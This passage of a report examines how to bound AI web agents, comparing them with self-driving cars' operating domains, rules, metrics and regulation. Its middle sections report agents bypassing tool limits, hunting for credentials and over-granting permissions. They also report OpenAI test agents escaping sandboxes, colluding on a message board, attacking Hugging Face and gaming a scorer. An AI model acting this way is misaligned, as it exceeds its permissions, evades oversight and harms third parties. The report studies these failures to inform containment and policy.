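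The limit applies only to the tool that uses the index. *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted* describes informal tests in which agents downloaded pages with an ordinary command-line program in about 180 of 261 runs. They usually tried the web tool first, then bypassed it to finish their tasks when they found it too limited. By default, commands that Codex runs on a user's computer can't reach the network, so this route is closed until someone turns network access on.

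### Narrow tools and written rules

A developer can also replace the browser with a few specific tools and write rules for using them. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop, run a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider.

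The harness enforces the rule regardless of the model's reasoning. Having the model reconsider is weaker than stopping, because the same model may repeat its mistake.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code runs, every hazardous action in a set of household robot tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. Its checks took only milliseconds. Writing the rules was harder to automate. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the robots, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone would still need to look for hazards the rules missed.

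A useful rule for the travel agent would be to ask the traveller whenever the final price is higher than the approved price. Like the limits on the agent's actions, this rule is much easier to enforce if the agent buys tickets through a tool that reports the price as a number than if it clicks through an airline's website.

Vardanyan recommends specialised tools with limits written in code, based on a year of running a browser agent in production. His agent completed about 85% of the 53 browser challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with 95.7% for people. He founded the company that makes the agent, so he has a stake in the approach. But his main argument, that a more capable model won't remove the danger of prompt injection, doesn't depend on that score.

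The tightest option is a closed world, such as a travel company copying its partners' schedules and fares every night and letting an agent plan trips using only that copy. A conventional program could then check the live price and make the booking. The agent would never read a stranger's review, but it would also miss a fare that appeared that morning. The company would still have to test the price check and booking on the live sites.

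### Permitted actions with wider effects

A limit on an agent's actions can fail if a person or another program will perform the forbidden action on the agent's behalf. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade someone to do what the agent is not allowed to do. If the travel agent can't cancel bookings but can write to the hotel, it could ask the receptionist to cancel one without breaking any rule about the cancellation tool. Shavit and colleagues suggest making agents communicate with the outside world only through monitored channels, but the monitor would have to assess what each message might cause.

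An agent can also look for another route when the expected one fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked it. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Both agents were working on legitimate tasks, so a list of approved tasks wouldn't have stopped them.

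Access also tends to grow after the original assessment. Someone adds a site to the allowlist, connects an email account or gives the agent a company card. Each addition may be reasonable by itself but dangerous when combined with access the agent already has. For example, reading passport details may be safe until the agent can also send email. The number of combinations grows quickly, since adding a tenth tool creates nine new pairs.

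Hsu and colleagues' profile for bank agents accounts for this by ordinarily requiring a new assessment when an agent gets new access. That requirement is harder to apply when users can grant permission with one click. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it selected a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic's classifier detected the mismatch, but a busy person might have approved the role.

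### OpenAI's agents leave their test environments

Isolation should prevent most of these leaks, because an agent can't misuse a site or an email account that it can't reach. In July 2026, while running a set of capture-the-flag tasks called ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its isolation had failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox, without internet access or permission to contact the others.

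The sandboxes had one opening, a shared internal service that agents could use to install software and that could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service, some previously unknown, to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandboxes beforehand.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

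The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but at that scale even a very low failure rate can make an escape likely. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 86%. The agents also weren't independent, because one that found a method could post it for the rest.

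Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the hidden information without solving the tasks. They then identified a risk that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. Both found that the scorer didn't make the check the agents feared. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received the same score.

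Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, much as Shavit and colleagues had imagined, and another agent objected. The agents therefore needed to know both what task was permitted and whose permission counted.

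OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity made the shared service fail, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing. The evaluations restarted, and the agents soon created a new message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening.

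OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, ChatGPT's harness and instructions made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

In their 2023 paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues recommended sandboxes but warned that existing ones might not contain highly capable agents. They also asked how a developer could test a sandbox against such an agent without risking a real escape. The incident supports their doubt, because OpenAI's testers had checked the sandbox against the attacks they knew and the agents found others.

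It is weaker evidence about ordinary bounded deployments, because these agents were trying to hack software, had reduced safeguards and used an unusually large amount of computing power on the problem. A travel-booking agent with five approved sites has little reason to attack its own network filter. But if its developer replaces the model with a much more capable one, an old test of the filter no longer shows that the agent can't get around it.

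METR's investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they didn't assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's own report.

### The response and California's lawsuit

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It began building more isolated sandboxes and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

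Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Alabama Attorney General (2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has filed a separate lawsuit.

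California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

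OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says it received an internal alert on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day, and then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. The difference matters for any isolated deployment, because an operator who learns of a breach from the victim has no working fallback.

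The court has yet to test these allegations. The state's argument depends on whether OpenAI had good reason to think its agents would stay inside after its staff had already seen some of them get out, not on whether the company intended them to stay.

### Where bounded agents work

Despite these failures, some companies find bounded agents useful enough to run every day. Anthropic reports that Adobe uses Claude Code to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. The agent runs with the classifier on, and engineers receive finished code changes to review. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their proposed code in the morning.

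Anthropic also found that business users who adopted the classifier completed about 25% more code changes, but users who chose to adopt it may already have differed from the rest. The company selected these examples to promote its product and didn't publish failure rates for them, so although they are good evidence that bounded agents can do useful work, they are weak evidence of how often those agents make serious mistakes.

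The examples have advantages that the travel agent lacks, because the company owns the code, can test a change before customers see it, and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Anthropic's classifier doesn't check ordinary edits inside a project folder, because developers can review and reverse them.

Even in coding, tight limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Garner Health, which made the classifier the default for its 550 employees, no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Its experience suggests that people may abandon a strict boundary if updating it takes too much work.

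### Is a tightly bounded agent just ordinary automation?

A sceptic could argue that an agent limited tightly enough to certify is ordinary automation. Shavit and colleagues' definition offers some support for this. They call a system more "agentic" if it can pursue harder goals in more complex environments, adapt better to unexpected events and work with less supervision. An allowlist simplifies the environment and a request for approval adds supervision, so both make the system less agentic.

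This is a good argument about some of the travel agent's work. Once the company has chosen the sites, capped the price and built a tool for holding a fare, a conventional program could complete the purchase, and it would be cheaper to run and easier to test. A language model would add little at that step and would be another source of error.

It is less convincing about choosing the trip, which takes judgment even in a simpler environment. An employee might write, "Get me to Lisbon in time for dinner on Thursday, but leave enough time between flights that I won't miss the connection." A form with fields for dates and airports can't easily capture that request, but a language model can interpret it, compare the available routes and explain its choice without leaving the approved sites.

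A closed environment can still require a capable system. In chess, the rules allow only certain moves and nothing can enter the game from outside, but no programmer could write down the right move for every position. Similarly, an agent confined to one code repository may have to find the cause of a fault that nobody has seen before.

The sceptic's argument also depends on what the developer wants to certify. Certifying a containment claim, such as the travel agent's spending limit, doesn't reduce the agent to ordinary automation, because the claim can hold while the agent chooses freely among trips. The quality of those choices is harder to certify, because each new site or tool may make the agent more useful but also gives the developer more to test.

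## What carries over from cars to web agents, and what does not?

Carmakers face a similar trade-off whenever they add a city or a type of road, because the car becomes more useful but they have more to test. Much of their approach would work for web agents too. A developer can tie its claims to stated conditions, enforce limits in software and widen them gradually. But a web agent does many jobs, while a car does one, and it works on pages that other people redesign at will rather than on roads that public authorities maintain. Carmakers can also measure exposure in miles, whereas agent developers haven't agreed on a comparable unit. The European Union approves automated cars for a stated domain, but agents have no equivalent approval.

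### Point by point

| Feature | Cars | Web agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tied to stated conditions | Roads, weather, speed | Sites, data, actions, model version | Yes |
| Limits enforced by software | Geofence | Allowlist, spending cap | Yes |
| Expansion in small steps | One city or road type at a time | One site, action or group of users at a time | Yes |
| A named fallback | The driver or the car | The user or the harness | Yes |
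| Reassessment after change | New software, new city | New model, new tool, redesigned page | Partly |
| Incident reporting | US companies must report certain crashes | A patchwork, partly voluntary | Yes, if someone requires it |
| A single task | Driving | Almost anything a person does online | No |
| Locality and slow change | A car affects what is near it | An agent can reach distant systems in seconds, and pages change overnight | No |
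| Common rules and upkeep | Traffic law and road authorities | Each site's owner decides | Not yet |
| Few attackers | Few people gain by confusing a car | Anyone who can post text can try | No |
| A measure of exposure | Miles | None agreed | No |
| Somewhere to stop | Usually the roadside | Depends on what the agent has already done | No |

Enforcing limits in software may be easier for agents than for cars, because a network filter can block every site that isn't on a list, while a car can't control the weather. Tesla drivers died on roads that the manual excluded but the software allowed. A developer makes the same mistake by telling an agent in its prompt not to use a tool that the harness still offers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to make the tool unavailable instead.

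The framework also describes Dayos, a business automation company that is expanding its agent's domain in steps. The agent handles IT requests from Dayos's own staff. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos says it will reconsider some of those as safeguards improve. Expanding by the consequences of a mistake seems a better fit for software than expanding mainly by place and road type, as Waymo does.

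Reassessment carries over less well. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who advised NHTSA on safety, gives an example of why cars need it. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct laser readings. Cummings warns that a fleet can become less accurate just by moving to a city with different buses.

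A car company chooses when to enter a new city and can study local conditions, such as the buses, first. An agent's developer can likewise retest after changing the model or adding a tool, but it doesn't choose when an airline redesigns its checkout page and can't test the agent on the new page beforehand.

### What the road provides

A car has only a few ways to act on the world, mainly steering, braking and accelerating, so its maker can describe the operating conditions without also specifying the actions. Hsu and colleagues borrow the ODD from driving but criticise this part of the comparison. They argue that agents can do far more than carry passengers between two points, so a claim about an agent needs more than one "conditioning axis". Their profile for bank agents has four of these axes.

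The criticism is slightly unfair to SAE, which already pairs a level of automation with an ODD, but it is right about actions. Two travel agents could use the same five sites under the same supervision, and one might only compare fares while the other spends the company's money. An ODD modelled closely on a car's would describe both in the same way.

Roads also have common rules. A red light means the same thing in Phoenix and San Francisco, and a public authority is responsible for repainting faded lane markings. Web standards specify how browsers display a button, but not whether clicking "Continue" holds a fare or buys it.

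Industry could supply some of these rules. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an assistant that works through structured channels, such as a dedicated booking interface, from one with free access to the open internet. IMDA notes that OpenAI, Google and Alipay have each developed a protocol for purchases by agents. If airlines adopted one, a command to hold a fare could mean the same thing on every participating site. A shared protocol would be the closest thing agents have to a motorway, but it would leave hotel descriptions and guest reviews as unreliable as before, because it would standardise only the transaction.

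Distance limits the damage a single car can do, but an agent can email a stranger in another country as easily as a colleague. Copies of the same software can also fail together, and this can happen faster with agents than with cars. Waymo's school-bus errors showed that cars can share a fault, but each car has to meet a bus before it can make the mistake, while a thousand agents can read the same misleading page in a minute.

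Stopping at the roadside is less dependable than the comparison suggests. Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut, and Cummings describes an earlier case in which a driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. But car companies at least knew what it meant for a car to stop, whereas an agent's developer has to work out what stopping means for each kind of task.

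### What could replace miles?

Miles are useful because every car company can count them the same way and compare them with human driving. But they are an imperfect measure, because a mile past a school carries different risks from a mile on an empty road. Waymo therefore weights its human benchmark by location.

For web agents, the obvious candidates are tasks, actions and irreversible actions. Suppose two AI travel agents run for a month. Agent A mostly compares fares and occasionally buys a ticket, while Agent B books whole trips. A harmful error here means a wrong purchase or message that nobody could undo.

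| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Irreversible actions | 500 | 3,000 |
| Harmful errors | 10 | 12 |
| **Errors per 1,000 tasks** | 1 | 6 |
| **Errors per 100,000 actions** | 5 | 6 |
| **Errors per 1,000 irreversible actions** | 20 | 4 |

Agent A looks six times safer per task, and Agent B looks five times safer per irreversible action. Their rates per action are nearly the same. A company estimating how much harm to expect from its current workload could reasonably use the rate per task. But if it is deciding which agent to trust with a payment card, it needs the rate per irreversible action, and should choose B.

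The unit also affects how much a clean record proves. If Agent A had made no harmful errors in its 10,000 tasks, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.03% per task. But only its 500 irreversible actions could have caused such an error, so the limit per irreversible action would be 0.6%, 20 times as high.

Actions are probably the worst of the three units, because the number of actions in a booking depends on the harness. An agent that fills in a form one field at a time performs more actions than one that submits the whole form with a single command. The first agent would have a lower error rate per action even if both made the same number of bad bookings.

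Counting irreversible actions is better but still leaves things out. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility is a property of the action itself and doesn't depend on who approves it. A non-refundable ticket is just as hard to undo if a person approved it, so approved purchases should count too. Reversibility can also change over time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday and impossible to cancel afterwards, so the developer has to say when it does the counting.

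The size of the harm matters as well. A $40 train ticket and a $2,000 flight would each count as one irreversible action. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that banks can measure a conventional model's exposure by the size of the portfolio it affects. A travel company could similarly report the money lost to errors per $1,000 spent. Neither the count of irreversible actions nor the money lost would include a passport number leaked in a web address by an agent that only reads pages, so data leaks need a separate count.

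Any average also depends on the mix of work. Take the shares of requests at Dayos, and suppose that an agent fails on 1% of the easiest group, 2% of the middle group and 10% of the riskiest. If it handles everything, it fails on 2.2% of requests:

> 0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.2%

If the company gives the riskiest requests to people instead, the agent's failure rate falls to about 1.3%. Narrowing the domain is sensible, but a customer who compared only the two averages would wrongly think the agent had improved. Reporting a separate failure rate for each group of requests would avoid this.

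Someone also has to publish how much agents are used, because it is hard to judge risk from even a careful count of incidents alone. For example, nobody can turn the incident count in California's complaint against OpenAI into a rate without knowing how many comparable test runs there were. Toner and colleagues suggest collecting data on what people use agents for and how much, which developers could provide in aggregated and anonymised form.

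### How much do cars tell us about AI in general?

Cummings (2023) takes the comparison further than most. She argues that self-driving software and language models rest on the same principles because both make statistical guesses, one about the next steering input and the other about the next word. She expects them to share the same weaknesses, including failures that are hard to predict and poor judgment when information is missing. One of her examples is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models.

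This is the weakest part of her case. Two systems that rely on statistics can have very different error rates, and both self-driving cars and language models have improved greatly since she wrote. Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and language models complete web tasks that 2023 models would have failed. Her examples show that such failures happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current agent will fail.

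Her lessons about organisations are more useful, because they don't depend on how the software works. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who build the system. The misconfigured network in Anthropic's hacking exercises is an example. She also says companies must maintain a system after release and consider what happens when many copies stop at once, which applies to agents as much as to cars.

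### Can developers choose autonomy separately?

SAE treats a car's level of automation as independent of its ODD. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar argument for agents. They say that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and where it works. They define five levels by the user's role, shown here with hypothetical travel examples:

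| Level | User's role | Booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and asks the agent to summarise fares |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as pay |
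| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

A company can therefore keep a very capable agent at level 2, or run a simple one at level 5 on an easy task. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they think it could be justified when the agent works in a closed environment.

Safin and Balta object that developers can't choose an agent's autonomy separately from its "agency", meaning what it can perceive and affect. People have fewer chances to correct the errors of a more autonomous agent, so Safin and Balta think its powers should be narrower. In their examples from public administration, an agent that monitors new legislation can run almost unsupervised because it can't change any official record, but an agent that files contracts by itself is much harder to justify.

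The two positions are compatible because Feng and colleagues describe which settings a developer can change, while Safin and Balta describe which combinations of settings are sensible. Safin and Balta's advice matters more for someone deploying an agent, though they offer it as a sketch and haven't measured where the acceptable combinations end. They also treat read-only access as fairly safe, which is more convincing for an official database than for web pages that strangers can edit.

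Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an argument, with evidence, that it never exceeds that level. An outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test the agent. A new tool or a different environment would require a renewal, although a minor change could get a quicker review.

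Renewing the certificate would be a problem on the live web, where some part of the environment changes every day. Under a strict reading, any change to a site's layout would void the certificate, so it would have to specify which changes matter. The certificate also wouldn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent might ask for approval exactly when it should and still recommend the wrong flight.

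Another difficulty with the proposed test is that its result depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The tester first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds human help until the agent passes a chosen success threshold, and the amount of help needed determines the level. A weaker model in the same harness would need more help.

### Who should set an agent's domain?

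A carmaker usually designs the vehicle, writes its ODD and can enforce it on every car it sells. For agents, several parties share this work. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers, app developers, deploying organisations and users. In a consensus report with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single participant can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

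It would make sense to divide the job by what each participant can control. The developer of a travel-booking agent knows which kinds of booking it has tested and can ship the agent with tight default limits. The travel company knows which sites it trusts and how much employees may spend. But a person who installs a browser agent at home has no test team or network administrator, so the developer of a consumer product should set and enforce most of the domain, as Waymo does for its passengers.

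Site owners could enforce part of it too, for example by accepting purchases only from agents that can prove whom they represent. IMDA recommends giving each agent a verifiable identity linked to a responsible person or department, and no more authority than the person who authorised it. It acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in NIST's series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission.

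Cummings wants regulators to define reasonable operating boundaries for systems that use AI and to issue permits accordingly. A permit is useful only to the extent that an examiner can check its conditions. UN Regulation 157 states its conditions as speeds, lanes and types of road. An examiner could check an agent's allowlist or spending limit just as easily, but would have no test for a condition such as "ordinary checkout pages".

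### What do official rules say about operating conditions?

In the European Union, an automated car needs approval before its maker can sell it, and the approval covers a declared ODD. The United States relies more on recalls after something has gone wrong. Agents face looser rules than cars do under either system.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an ODD with its concept of "intended purpose", which is the use a provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A similar rule would have made it hard for Tesla to treat driving on unsuitable roads as solely the driver's responsibility.

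The Act largely leaves it to the provider to decide what those conditions are. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, and doesn't measure how reliably a deployed agent works. A provider could also describe a general web agent's purpose so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. Booking business travel probably isn't a high-risk use under the Act, so the travel agent's developer wouldn't face the strictest duties anyway.

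Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published by IMDA, gives more specific advice. It asks organisations to limit an agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect, and to release it gradually while monitoring it. It also recommends human approval for irreversible or unusual actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. Most of these limits are meant to contain the agent. The framework treats contact with outside systems as a source of risk, but it doesn't provide a way to specify which web pages an agent can handle.

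NIST has so far concentrated on security. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in the year and asked for public comments on securing agents. Some of its questions were about limits on deployment. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that nearly all the respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. Extending them would be quicker, but Hsu and colleagues note that NIST's main framework for AI risk has no concept of an operating domain to extend. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The classification could help developers write the part of a domain that describes attackers.

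The US government has also addressed what to do when an agent escapes containment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include notifying the government, and checking and strengthening containment before restarting. OpenAI's hasty restart in July shows why the containment check matters.

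The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight. This resembles a domain exit, but it covers only exits the agent itself causes. If an attacker hijacks the travel agent through a hotel review, the definition appears to exclude the case because the attacker gave the instruction. It also excludes the case where an airline changes a button and the agent buys the wrong ticket, because the agent hasn't compromised any control. An incident register based on this definition would miss two of the main ways a web agent can fail. US crash reports are broader, since a company has to report a serious crash whatever caused it.

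In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models. The new letter, SR 26-2, is their most relevant guidance for agents, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For conventional models, the letter says that use beyond the intended purpose adds risk, and it recommends further analysis and a review of controls before a bank extends a model to a new use. That would be good advice for agents too. But the letter isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

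Hsu and colleagues say that this exclusion has left a gap in supervisors' expectations, which their profile is meant to fill. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the letter as leaving agents under the general risk management expectations that apply to every bank. Both readings can be right, because a bank must manage the risks of its agents but has no agreed way to state the conditions under which they work. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including agents.
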